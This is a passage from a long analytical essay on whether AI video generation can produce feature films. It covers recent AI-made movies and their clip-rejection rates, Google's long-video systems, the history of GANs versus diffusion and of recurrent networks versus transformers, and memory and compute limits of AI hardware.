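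Each prompt for the video model was about 3,000 words long and produced about 15 seconds of video. The team had to specify the camera, lens and lighting, and even that objects should obey gravity. They generated 16,181 clips to get 253 finished shots for the first 25 minutes.

Reviewers were unconvinced. *The AI Movie ‘Hell Grind’ Made Me Feel Something Real* (2026) describes a flashback to the hero's childhood that briefly moved the reviewer, until the characters began to laugh in unison with their eyes wide open. Graham Barlow, who attended a London screening, says in the full title of *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in just two weeks* (2026) that Hollywood can stop worrying for now. JoBlo's critic doubted the whole idea but tried to keep an open mind. According to FutureSearch, the resulting review, *We Saw a Full-Length AI-Generated Feature at Cannes*, criticized a nonsensical plot,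 awkward dialogue, weak fight choreography and accents that changed.

Higgsfield's second film, *The Cully Hill Boys*, came out on 6 August. It is a crime comedy of about 110 minutes, set among rappers in London, and uses licensed likenesses of real celebrities. A human screenwriter had been trying to sell the script for years. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that the crew of 28, about half of them with film experience, built a library of characters, places and props to reuse in every scene. Both Daily Maverick and Semafor's *AI startup produces fully AI-generated feature-length film* (2026) give a budget of 2 million dollars and a production time of four weeks. Daily Maverick reports that the computing bill was almost the whole budget, while Semafor reports that it was half.

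The newsletter Continental Wire summarises a Guardian feature that compared the two films. The Guardian's writer thought the characters in *Hell Grind* could show only one emotion per shot but found *The Cully Hill Boys* funny. Continental Wire concludes that the technology went from stiff to watchable in three months.

Better technology probably explains part of the improvement. The second film used Seedance 2.5, and the team could generate segments of about 30 seconds instead of 15. But the film also had four times the budget, nearly twice the crew and twice the production time, and its broad comedy suits actors who exaggerate. Comparing the two films can't show how much each of these factors contributed.

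China's first AI-made feature with a permit for public screening took much longer to make. Bona Film Group, known for large war films, released the science-fiction story about the ancient Sanxingdui bronzes on 23 October 2026. AI generated all of the pictures and some of the sound. Li (2026), in *首部AI电影进院线* in the magazine Caijing, puts the cost on the order of ten million yuan, and the company estimates that conventional production would have cost at least 300 million. Nearly a hundred people worked on the film for more than two years, producing over 1.2 million base images and revising the whole film more than a hundred times.

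The team did much of this work because better models kept appearing. Each time, scenes from the old model looked poor beside scenes from the new one, so the team remade them. Viewers could still see the mismatch, because some scenes looked like animation and others almost like live action. One viewer, who was preparing his own AI film, noticed weak continuity between scenes and mouths that didn't match the speech. The producer, Quji Xiaojiang, told Caijing that the team used editing to create continuity that the models could not produce.

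The latest example is *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science-fiction film directed by Zack London. *First major film made with AI imagery opens in cinemas* (2026) reports in December that the film is opening in Los Angeles, with a wider release planned for January. AI made every image, but the voices and music are human. The film had a crew of about 31, and London says the team worked 60-hour weeks for a year.

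### Why box office is a separate question

By 2 November the Sanxingdui film had sold about 57,000 tickets and earned 1.678 million yuan, well short of its cost. Average attendance never exceeded 1.2 people per screening, and on two weekdays it was 0.3. When a Caijing reporter went to see it in Beijing, there was one person in the audience.

These figures are weak evidence of the film's quality, because nearly everyone who stayed away had not seen it. They may have disliked the trailer, the subject or the idea of an AI film. Dellinger notes in *Grimes Shows Off Her Acting Chops in New AI Movie* that audiences have shown little enthusiasm for AI films so far. Popularity would be equally weak evidence that a film is good. London has a large following on YouTube, and Dellinger points out that other YouTube directors filled cinemas in 2026 with their subscribers' help. If *Gods Don't Give Gifts*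 does well, its audience may have come for the director.

### How much of the footage do film-makers use?

The share of generated clips that are used in the finished production measures a model's reliability more directly, but the available figures measure different things.

| Work | Clips generated | Clips or shots used | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The House on the Borderland*, 108 minutes | 6,358 | 849 | 13% |
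| Kalshi advertisement | 300–400 | 15 | 4–5% |
| *Hell Grind*, first 25 minutes | 16,181 | 253 | 1.6% |

The *Hell Grind* team was probably harder to please than the hobbyist, which would explain the eightfold difference in the share of clips kept better than a difference in the models' reliability. A director may reject a faultless clip because the actor looks bored, while the hobbyist kept many clips with obvious faults after several failed attempts to replace them. The share of clips kept therefore depends on the filmmaker's standards as well as the quality of the models.

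The units differ too. The hobbyist's clips averaged 7.6 seconds in the finished film. *Hell Grind*'s clips were about twice that length, but its shots averaged only six seconds, so the team discarded most of the footage in even the good clips. Measured in seconds, it used about 0.6% of its footage, or 25 minutes out of 67 hours. The team may also have done a good deal of learning while making these first 25 minutes, since it originally planned a series. The Sanxingdui film can't go in the table because its 1.2 million items were still images. If its shots were as short as those in *Hell Grind*, the team made about 1,200 images per shot, including those for scenes it remade with newer models.

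Waste on this scale is affordable. At the rate of its first 25 minutes, all of *Hell Grind* would have taken about 61,000 clips. Jean Leon reports in *Google Upgrades Its AI Video Generator to Make 15 Second Clips* that Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash costs 7 cents a second, so this many 15-second clips would now cost about $65,000. Selecting from the clips is harder. Watching every clip once would take about 256 hours, and the viewer would then have to remember which ones matched. A system with full quality has to do that selection itself.

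### Can software do the selecting?

Google has built four systems that use existing models to generate long videos. Google Research's *Automating coherent long-form video generation*, from September 2026, presents them as a way to stop characters from changing appearance and early mistakes from spreading through the rest of a video.

Of these systems, the one in *A2RD* (Do, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes the longest videos. A language model first reads the story and lists the characters and places, and an image model draws a reference picture of each. The system then makes the video in segments of about seven or eight seconds. For each segment, it looks up the relevant earlier ones, including written notes on what everything looked like and where it stood. It generates three versions of the frame that begins or ends the segment, scores them from 1 to 10 on criteria such as consistency and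 physical plausibility, and improves the best one. Then it does the same with the clip. A segment can take up to six images and six clips before the system saves it and adds new notes.

The system also chooses between two ways of making a clip. It can fix only the first frame, which looks natural but lets details drift. Or it can fix both the first and last frames and have the video model fill in the rest, which keeps details steady but can make the action stiff. When the researchers forced the system to fix both frames for every clip, consistency rose slightly, but the story coherence score fell from 0.90 to 0.71.

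The notes mattered most. Removing them lowered the character consistency score from 0.74 to 0.51. Extra attempts alone helped less. When the team gave a rival system as many attempts per segment as Google's system and picked the best, its average consistency rose from 0.65 to 0.71, still below the 0.73 that Google's system scored without extra attempts.

Seven people rated one-minute videos on a scale where 5 means excellent. Google's system averaged 4.68, and the best rival averaged 3.93. For longer videos, the researchers used a harder test in which people, objects and places disappear for at least ten segments and then return. A language model counted the segments that had no obvious, unexplained change.

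| Length of video | Characters | Surroundings | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, 40 segments | 96.7% | 91.8% | 95.0% |
| 10 minutes, 80 segments | 90.5% | 84.0% | 91.5% |

About three segments had an obvious error in the surroundings in a five-minute video, compared with about thirteen in a ten-minute video. Errors rose fourfold while the length only doubled, so the system was getting less reliable as it went on. The exact ratio doesn't mean much, because the team tested only ten of the longer stories and they were different from the shorter ones. But a ninety-minute film would be nine times as long as the ten-minute video, and its surroundings would have to stay right in every segment.

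The true error rate is probably higher. When Do and colleagues checked a sample of the language model's verdicts, they agreed with 80% of them, and they warn that the model misses subtle inconsistencies, which are very common. The scores for story are even less certain, since a Google model judged the work of a system built from Google models. A language model also drafted the test stories, and the scores do not measure whether anyone would want to watch the results.

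The gain in consistency is still good evidence for current methods, because it came from an added tool rather than a new method. The researchers did not retrain the video model or change its design. Attaching the same system to two smaller, openly available video models raised character consistency from about 0.5 to 0.7 for both. The system reduced a fault that many people blame on the models themselves.

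*Co-Director* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) automates the creative direction of advertisements. The program chooses one of three selling strategies, one of three ways of telling the story and one of four visual styles, makes the whole advertisement, and has a model score the result. It then tries another combination, favouring choices that scored well or that it has rarely tested. *Google Research présente un co-réalisateur vidéo IA* (2026), a machine-written summary on the French news site Le Fil IA, reports that people rated the results 3.96 out of 5. CANVAS keeps a visual record of characters, places and props, and improved the continuity of backgrounds by 21.6%. VQQA generates questions about a finished clip and uses the answers to rewrite the instructions.

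Song and colleagues contrast this automation with the AI films that Google DeepMind made with the director Darren Aronofsky, which had a creative team of 200 people. An advertisement is a much easier target than those films because it is short and a program can check whether the logo is right.

### Which faults are shrinking?

Clips have become longer. Elmoghany, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *A Survey on Long Video Storytelling Generation* that the best methods could make videos of only 5 to 16 seconds. A year later Seedance 2.5 could make 30 seconds at a time, and the developer of Kino, a Chinese model, was promising a minute by the end of 2026. Prices have also fallen. Google's fast video model cost 10 cents a second in July and 7 cents after the latest update.

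Faces and clothes have become more consistent, partly because newer models accept reference pictures. According to Leon, Google's updated model keeps a face, garment or logo stable while the camera circles it, and matches lips to speech better than before.

Movement has improved less. Google itself lists fast sports and complex physics as weak points of the new model, which fits the PVBench results on mechanics.

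Acting is harder to assess. London told the Guardian that directing an AI performance is like working a marionette, with separate instructions for a glance, a blink and a trembling lip. A plain request for an emotion tends to produce soap-opera acting. The actor Tye Sheridan, who co-founded an AI company for film-makers, wonders whether the tools are "designed to cut to an average". *The Cully Hill Boys* suggests that this problem has shrunk for comic characters, but nobody has yet shown the same for a quiet drama.

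Tim Webber, creative director of the visual-effects company Framestore, argues in Takoe Kino's *«Не бойся мертвых»* (2026) that the models learn only from the outside of things and have a very long way to go before they can produce real acting. He may be right about how they learn, but that doesn't settle what they can produce. An audience sees only the outside of a human actor too, so a model that copied it well enough would reproduce everything viewers can observe.

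Current methods have improved least at judging the work. The hobbyist's models could not detect that a storyboard was an hour too short, and the makers of every successful film so far have chosen the shots themselves.

### Why mathematics moved faster

Language models improved far more in mathematics over the same period. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems, and the best score on its hardest part, Tier 4, was about 5% in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed two months later. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

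Results rose above 5% within 14 months, so that figure was not a ceiling. The poor quality of today's AI films is therefore weak evidence that their method has a ceiling. The improvement is also evidence against the idea that accumulating errors must ruin long works, since a single wrong step invalidates a long proof.

One explanation is that programs can verify proofs but can't reliably judge scenes. On this view, current models are already good at generating, and the missing part is a reliable way to judge the results.

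Money may explain some of the difference. Companies have put a lot of computing power into reasoning, which helps with programming and other work that customers pay for, while OpenAI took chips away from video. The systems also differ. A language model wrote the proofs and mostly separate video models made the films, so a method could have a ceiling in video even if it has none in mathematics.

Physics in video is an awkward case for the view that checking is all that matters, because video models still do badly on mechanics even though a program can measure whether a ball falls correctly, as PVBench does. Perhaps developers have not trained their models against such measurements, or perhaps today's video models learn little from them. A company could find out by using a physics checker as the reward in reinforcement learning. If the scores then rose as they did in mathematics, the main obstacle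 would have been the lack of such a checker in training. If they hardly moved despite a large effort, that would be much stronger evidence of a ceiling than sceptics have now. The experiment would not test acting or plot.

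## Did earlier advances in generative AI need new methods?

Generative AI has changed methods before. Image generators switched to a new learning principle around 2021, and language models switched to a new architecture after 2017. These changes are a closer precedent than steam engines. Researchers have since returned to the older methods to test how much more they could have improved.

### How adversarial networks make pictures

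Until about 2021, the best image generators were generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator tries to tell the generator's pictures from real photographs. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, write the contest as a single score:

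score = average of f(D(fake)) + average of f(−D(real)), where f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t))

D is the discriminator's output for a picture, and in this formula a high value means "fake". Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the formula's score and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator can't distinguish fakes from real photographs and gives every picture 0, the score is −1.39. If it gives fakes 3 and real photographs −3, the score rises to −0.10, close to the maximum of zero.

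In a GAN, each network's task changes whenever the other improves, so training can become unstable. It can also end in mode collapse, where the generator makes only a few kinds of picture that get past the discriminator. A diffusion model has no competing network, and its error is the distance between its prediction and a fixed right answer, which makes training much steadier. But it needs dozens or hundreds of passes through the network to make a picture, while a GAN needs one.

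### How diffusion overtook GANs

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced diffusion models in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), but the models didn't produce very good pictures until five years later. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), Ho, Jain and Abbeel reached a record FID of 3.17 (lower is better) on a standard set of tiny photographs. On larger pictures, their model was only about as good as a GAN from 2017.

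A year later, the diffusion model in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) overtook the best GAN on ImageNet, a varied collection of labelled photographs. At 256 × 256 pixels it scored 4.59, compared with 6.95 for BigGAN-deep. It also covered much more of the variety in the photographs. For example, it could draw a tench without a person holding it.

The diffusion model beat the GAN only with the help of a technique called guidance. Without it, the same model scored 10.94, clearly worse than the GAN. Guidance uses a second network, which recognises objects, to push each step towards the requested kind of picture. This makes the results more convincing but somewhat less varied, a trade-off that GANs could already make. Dhariwal and Nichol also thought that GANs had stayed ahead partly because researchers had spent years refining their architectures. The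 diffusion model also had about five times as many parameters as BigGAN-deep, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

Diffusion took the lead six years after it was first described, and for most of that time GANs made better pictures of difficult subjects. Parsons's turbine was similarly slow to develop, taking seven years from the first machine to one that could match a piston engine.

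### Had the old method reached its limit?

Simply enlarging a GAN did not improve its images. Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, took a well-known GAN, adapted it to follow written descriptions and gave it 5.7 times as many parameters. Its FID got worse, from 29.9 to 34.1. Someone who stopped there could have concluded that GANs had reached their limit.

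The team then changed the design by adding attention, the transformer's way of relating distant parts of the input, letting the network choose its filters to suit the description, and having the discriminator judge each picture at several resolutions. After these changes, making the network larger helped. The finished system, GigaGAN, had a billion parameters and an FID of 9.09, against 9.62 for the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5. It made a picture in 0.13 seconds, compared with 2.9 for Stable Diffusion. However, a better FID does not always mean a better picture. The team admitted that GigaGAN's pictures did not look as good as those of OpenAI's DALL·E 2, which had a worse FID of 10.39.

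Huang and colleagues worked on the instability itself. In their version, the discriminator compares each fake with a real photograph:

score = average of f(D(fake) − D(real))

In the older contest, the generator can succeed by moving all its fakes just past a single boundary between "real" and "fake". Comparing pictures in pairs removes that boundary. On a test with 1,000 kinds of picture, a generator trained with the older score produced 693 kinds, and one trained with the new score produced all 1,000. Both needed two extra penalties to keep training stable, and both failed with only one.

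With this score and a modernised network, the GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on photographs of faces, compared with 3.78 for its predecessor StyleGAN2 and 4.98 for a diffusion model that took 200 steps. On small ImageNet pictures, 64 pixels across, its FID was 2.09, against 2.23 for the best diffusion model in the comparison. That lead is doubtful, because Dhariwal and Nichol had reported 2.07 on the same kind of test in 2021. Huang's comparison lists a different setting of their model, which had an FID of 2.91. The team had not tried the new GAN on large ImageNet pictures or on written descriptions.

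In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) did test the larger pictures. They built both networks from transformers and trained four sizes, and the larger models were consistently better. The table compares their best model with others on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels.

| Model | Method | Passes per picture | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep, 2018 | GAN | 1 | 6.95 |
| Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021 | Diffusion | 250 | 4.59 |
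| DiT-XL/2, 2022 | Diffusion | 500 | 2.27 |
| GAT-XL/2, 2025 | GAN | 1 | 2.18 |
| LightningDiT-XL/2, by 2025 | Diffusion | 500 | 1.35 |

GANs therefore cut their score by more than two thirds after most researchers had switched to other methods. The 2025 GAN beats the diffusion model that overtook GANs in 2021, but the best diffusion model is well ahead of both. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) used human judges as well as automatic scores, and found that a GAN with 166 million parameters did about as well as a diffusion transformer with 675 million.

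So GANs could still have improved a lot in 2021. Diffusion's practical advantage was that its models were much easier to enlarge. As Hyun and colleagues point out, developers can train diffusion transformers of different sizes with the same settings, but GAN training tends to become unstable as the network grows. Their remedy is to reduce the size of each training adjustment in proportion to the network's width, a simple rule that nobody was using for GANs in 2018. If developers had used it then, diffusion might have taken longer to overtake GANs.

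The 2025 GAN uses transformers, compressed pictures and graded noise taken from diffusion research, so the late improvement is only partly due to the old method. All these experiments also used still pictures, so they don't show that GANs could have produced today's video.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

Before the transformer, most language models were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The summary has a fixed size, so a detail from ten pages back may be lost by the time it matters. The best-known version, the LSTM, has extra controls over what to keep or discard. Recurrent networks are also slow to train because they must finish processing each token before starting the next. A transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones, and it can process a whole passage at once during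 training. Both kinds of network learn by predicting the next token, so the transformer changed the architecture but not the learning principle.

How much did it matter? Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared their errors on standard texts. They fitted a version of the scaling law in which each year of research has the same effect as a larger model and more data:

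effective size = N × e^(a × years), effective data = D × e^(b × years)

By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, though the figure could be anywhere from four and a half to fourteen. From 2014 to 2023, that reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000. Over the same period, developers increased the compute they used about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to scaling and the rest to better algorithms. The transformer alone had the same effect as using about 7.2 times as much compute, with a plausible range of 3.3 to 45.7. That equals nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

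These numbers depend on bold assumptions. No pair of models in the collection shows a saving close to 22,000 times. The formula also treats all laboratories as equally advanced in any given year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho concedes that this is clearly false and mentions a critic's calculation that progress may have been up to nine times slower.

### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

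A larger problem is that Ho's formula gives a new algorithm the same value at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer, put back older components one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most components made a difference of less than a factor of two. All the improvements together, including the step from LSTM to transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, far less than 22,000. Multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

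They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, and the gap between them widened as the models improved. To reach a fairly poor error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a better one, it needed 29 times as much. The reason is that the transformer's error falls along a steeper curve. Suppose the avoidable error falls as C^(−p) for the LSTM and C^(−q) for the transformer, where C is compute and q is larger than p. To match a transformer trained with compute C, the LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(q/p), so

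saving ∝ C^(q/p − 1)

If q exceeded p by 0.25, a millionfold increase in compute would make the saving about 32 times as large without any new invention.

Extended to the compute of a leading 2023 model, the curves give a 3,360-fold total gain in compute efficiency since the LSTM. This is the product of a factor of 352 from the transformer, 3.7 from the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann's team recommended, and only 2.6 from everything else. At 10¹⁶ calculations, a very small training run, the total gain might be only about 20-fold. The second largest factor, the better balance, isn't a new method, since developers only had to choose a different model size and amount of data.

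The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Ho notes that the extrapolation covers about five powers of ten. When he naively extends the curves to somewhat more compute, the saving rises to a factor of over 20,000. Gundlach and colleagues left out newer recurrent designs such as Hochreiter's xLSTM. They also warn that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs and that better settings might narrow the gap, which is plausible given what happened when researchers returned to GANs. I trust the finding that the gap grows with scale much more than the figure of 352.

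The same evidence can show fast progress or none, depending on the baseline. Gundlach's team considers a series of ever larger transformers that use more compute but keep the same design, a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so its yearly progress against that baseline is zero.

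This makes it impossible to separate the contributions of scale and method. The transformer would have been a modest improvement without much more compute, and the extra compute would have helped much less with no transformer to use it. It also makes a successor harder to find, because a small test may hide a new design's advantage. Some designs might do worse than the transformer when small and better when large, as the turbine did against the steam engine. But most designs that do badly in small tests are probably bad, and a full-size test is very expensive.

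Economists often treat AI capability as the quality of the algorithms multiplied by compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects that formula because past algorithmic progress has helped more at large scales. It considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. If that is closer to the truth, AI systems doing research might invent a better method quickly but still have to wait for more data centres to benefit from it.

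Since the transformer, better data may have mattered more than better designs. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. The newer text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The models were tiny, trained with at most a hundred-thousandth of Olmo 3's compute, and the tests were easy. The experimenters think the newer designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment this small can't measure.

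### The slowdown of 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on its predecessors by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Understanding AI lists several similar reports from the same week. Bloomberg wrote that a new version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of the company's expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that May, told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that an age of "wonder and discovery" had returned. A year later he instead dated the age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 and placed most of the 2010s in an age of research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*.

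The next advance came before these reports appeared, when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that this improves a model about as much as using ten times the compute in basic training, though reasoning models are much more expensive to run. Ho's team estimated roughly the same gain for the transformer. The two figures come from different methods and scales, but they suggest that an added training stage can improve a model as much as a new architecture.

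Many observers still expected a plateau. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked whether AI would stay about as good as it was for a while. He compared basic training to building a car and the later stages to tuning it, and doubted that tuning could bring more large leaps. About a year later, a language model solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. Companies had turned to the later stages of training, as Newport said, but these stages took them further than he expected. Basic training also kept improving, as OpenAI's later error figures show.

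Reasoning models belong in the second row of the table of four sizes because they add a training stage, so they are not a method shift in the sense used here. But they were more than an enlargement, and people who expected bigger basic training alone to keep working as before were also wrong. The companies got past the slowdown with reinforcement learning, which wasn't new. According to Transformer, it had been DeepMind's main approach before 2017.

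This is the best evidence against waiting for a new method like the turbine. When one kind of scaling produced smaller gains than expected, a medium-sized change was enough, and it arrived before most people had noticed the problem. But the change worked best where a program could check the answers, so a slowdown in film-making models might be harder to overcome.

### Candidates for the next method

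Even companies that rely heavily on scaling are looking for alternatives. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. Most of the candidates exist only in fairly small versions. If a new architecture's advantages appear only at scale, it is hard to judge from a small version.

**More efficient memory.** An ordinary transformer needs a lot of computation to process long inputs. Some newer models replace most of its layers with ones that keep a fixed-size summary, much like the recurrent networks that transformers replaced, and leave a few ordinary layers to look up exact details. DeepSeek-V4's redesign also reduces this computation, at full commercial scale. Such a design isn't a method shift if it only does the same work for less money, but it might become one if it let a model keep all 82 million tokens of a ninety-minute film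 in its context.

**Text diffusion** makes a language model work more like an image generator. A word can't be slightly noisy the way a pixel can, so training usually hides random words and the model learns to restore them. To write, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills in many at once, over several rounds. This could be much faster than writing one token at a time, and the model can use the text on both sides of a gap. Text diffusion is a new learning exercise, so it would count as a method shift. By 2025 researchers had trained such models with eight billion parameters, a quarter the size of Olmo 3.

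Some models make video in order, removing the noise from one frame, or a short group of frames, then using the result as the starting point for the next. MIT's hybrid system works in a similar way. Video that responds to a user has to be made in order, because the next frame depends on what the user does. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a realistic place that a user or a program can explore for a few minutes, several times as long as the longest ordinary clips. Users can do little there besides walk and jump. World Labs, which makes a similar model, says that both models show "what a viewer would see, not what is", and that their cities fall apart when someone tries to drive through them. Showing what a viewer would see might be enough for a film, as long as it stayed consistent from scene to scene.

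Oliver Cameron, who runs the start-up Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". They will need far more data to improve as much as GPT-3 did over GPT-2, so world models, a supposed alternative to scaling, would also need a great deal of scaling.

LeCun proposes the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA model compresses its input into an abstract description that leaves out unimportant details, then predicts the next description instead of the next picture. It doesn't have to predict the position of every leaf on a tree to predict that a ball will fall. A robot using one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, moved particular objects on command although it had never seen them before. Planning with such models still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, has raised more than a billion dollars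 and has no plans yet to earn revenue.

JEPA is a new learning principle, but it leaves out the details that a film has to show. A film-making system could use it to plan what happens, but would still need something like a diffusion model to draw the pictures. The successor would then be a hybrid, like the subway engines with turbines attached.

**Language models with explicit rules.** Yuan Cao's Unreasonable Labs joins a language model to a symbolic procedure, a program that works on explicit concepts and the links between them. Cao compares a language model to a net that has small holes however tightly it is woven. The symbolic part should be able to add new concepts after training, which a model with fixed parameters can't do. The company raised 13.5 million dollars in March 2026, about one percent of what its largest rivals have raised. Its main public result is the butterfly-wing sheet,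 which an ordinary language model seemed able to imitate. A modest form of the idea, such as the written notes in Google's long-video system, may be more useful for films.

**Learning without human examples.** David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over a billion dollars in April 2026 and has no product. Its best precedent is AlphaZero, a program from Silver's time at DeepMind that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself. It beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, without studying any human games. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so AlphaZero could play as many games as it needed, and each game could be scored automatically. Films have no fixed rules or clear winner, and a system trained without human work would have no obvious way to learn what people enjoy. Silver doesn't seem to be aiming at films. When he announced the company,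 he wrote that generative language, video and code were "in good hands" with others.

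## Could the decisive change come from hardware?

Every candidate for the next method has to run on chips, and companies design most AI chips around the models they already sell. A new chip could make today's models cheaper to run, or it could make a different kind of model practical. Steam engineers didn't need this distinction because the turbine was both a new principle and a new machine, whereas an AI model can move to another chip and still be the same model.

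### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) named the problem of ideas succeeding because they suit the available machines and software, not because they are better than their rivals. Six years later, Hooker raised a different problem, saying that scaling laws were broken.

Hooker's main example is the deep neural network, which has many layers. Training one depends on backpropagation, which calculates how much each of the network's internal numbers contributed to an error. Researchers invented backpropagation in 1963 and had reinvented it twice by 1988. In 1989 they combined it with a type of network that later dominated image recognition, but researchers did not widely accept deep networks until around 2012.

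The delay came largely from the processors. An ordinary processor follows complicated instructions a few at a time and fetches data through a narrow channel. A neural network needs huge numbers of simple, independent multiplications. Graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, do thousands of these at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

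Google's network shows that the old processors could train a deep network if someone paid for enough of them. GPUs therefore removed only a cost barrier, but the cost had been so high that few people could test the idea. Engineers had tried to build special chips for neural networks around 1990, including an analogue one, but gave up because every revision required paying for new silicon and there was no mass market. Gamers paid for the development of GPUs, much as shipowners who wanted electric light paid for early turbines.

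The transformer also suited the hardware because it processes a whole passage at once during training. A GPU can fetch one of the model's internal numbers from memory and use it for thousands of tokens, whereas a recurrent network leaves much of the GPU idle. This speed gain is in addition to the saving in calculations that Gundlach's team measured.

Capsule networks were less lucky. They were designed to cope better with rotated objects than existing image networks, but while they run reasonably well on ordinary processors, they run very badly on GPUs and Google's own AI chips. That doesn't prove they would have been better, and Hooker admits it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

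### Moving numbers costs more than multiplying them

A GPU is much less suited to generating text than to training. As *A3C3* (2026) explains, the chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory for every new token. Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters, which take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. The H100 chips that trained it can read at most about 4,100 gigabytes a second, according to the memory figures in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). The chips can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and each token takes two per parameter, a multiplication and an addition.

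| For one token, on one chip | Reading the parameters | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 64 gigabytes | 64 billion calculations |
| Time | 15.6 milliseconds | 0.065 milliseconds |
| Energy | 2.6 joules | 0.01 joules |

The energy figures are based on typical values from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which are about 5 trillionths of a joule to fetch one bit from memory and 0.15 trillionths for one calculation. The chip could write at most 64 tokens a second for a single user, and its arithmetic units would be busy 0.4% of the time.

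Companies reduce this waste by serving many users together, so that reading the parameters once produces a token for each user. In this example, the two times would be equal at about 240 users. In practice, the chip must also read each user's earlier tokens separately, which takes longer as conversations grow. Many companies now use one group of chips to read prompts and another to write answers, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes. *FengHuang* (2025) found that the model Qwen3 moves about 100 times as much data per calculation when writing as when reading a prompt.

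According to Ma and Patterson, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while the speed of their memory rose only 17-fold. The fast memory these chips need also became about 35% more expensive per gigabyte from 2023 to 2025.

### Why long video is expensive

Video models, by contrast, are limited by arithmetic, so faster memory would hardly help them. Suppose a model with five billion parameters removes noise from a clip of 75,600 tokens, the length of a five-second Wan clip. In each round, it reads its parameters once, in about 2.4 milliseconds, and applies them to every token. Applying them takes about 756 trillion calculations, or three quarters of a second at the chip's top speed. The arithmetic takes about 300 times as long as the reading, and 40 rounds take half a minute.

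This still leaves out the work of relating every token to all the others, which grows with the square of the length. A ninety-minute film is as long as 1,080 five-second clips, so making it in one piece would take 1,080 times as much of this work as making the clips separately. If this were the only work, a chip 200 times as fast could make a clip only about 14 times as long in the same time, or 70 seconds instead of five. Better hardware can therefore make clips much cheaper, but a film-making system would still need a way to avoid comparing every token with all the others, such as the written notes in Google's long-video system.

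### How much better can ordinary chips get?

Nearly all processors use CMOS, a way of building circuits from transistors that store information as electric charge and lose most of that energy as heat when they switch. Ho and colleagues estimated the least energy that one calculation could take:

energy = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first term is for the transistors, where Q is the energy lost per switch and N is the number of switches. The second is for the wires, where C is the capacitance per metre, L is the average length of a wire and V is the voltage. This term assumes one wire for each switch. The team chose a plausible range for each quantity, drew random values from those ranges many times and looked at the spread of the results.

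Ho and colleagues' central estimate leaves room for chips about 207 times as efficient as the H100. The uncertainty is large, with a range of about 40 to 1,000 times within one standard deviation. GPUs had been doubling their efficiency about every 2.7 years, and at that pace they would reach a 207-fold gain in the mid-2040s. The estimate mainly covers the wires inside the arithmetic unit and leaves out trips to outside memory, which used more energy in the Olmo example. They also left out analogue, optical and reversible designs, as well as chips that calculate inside the memory.

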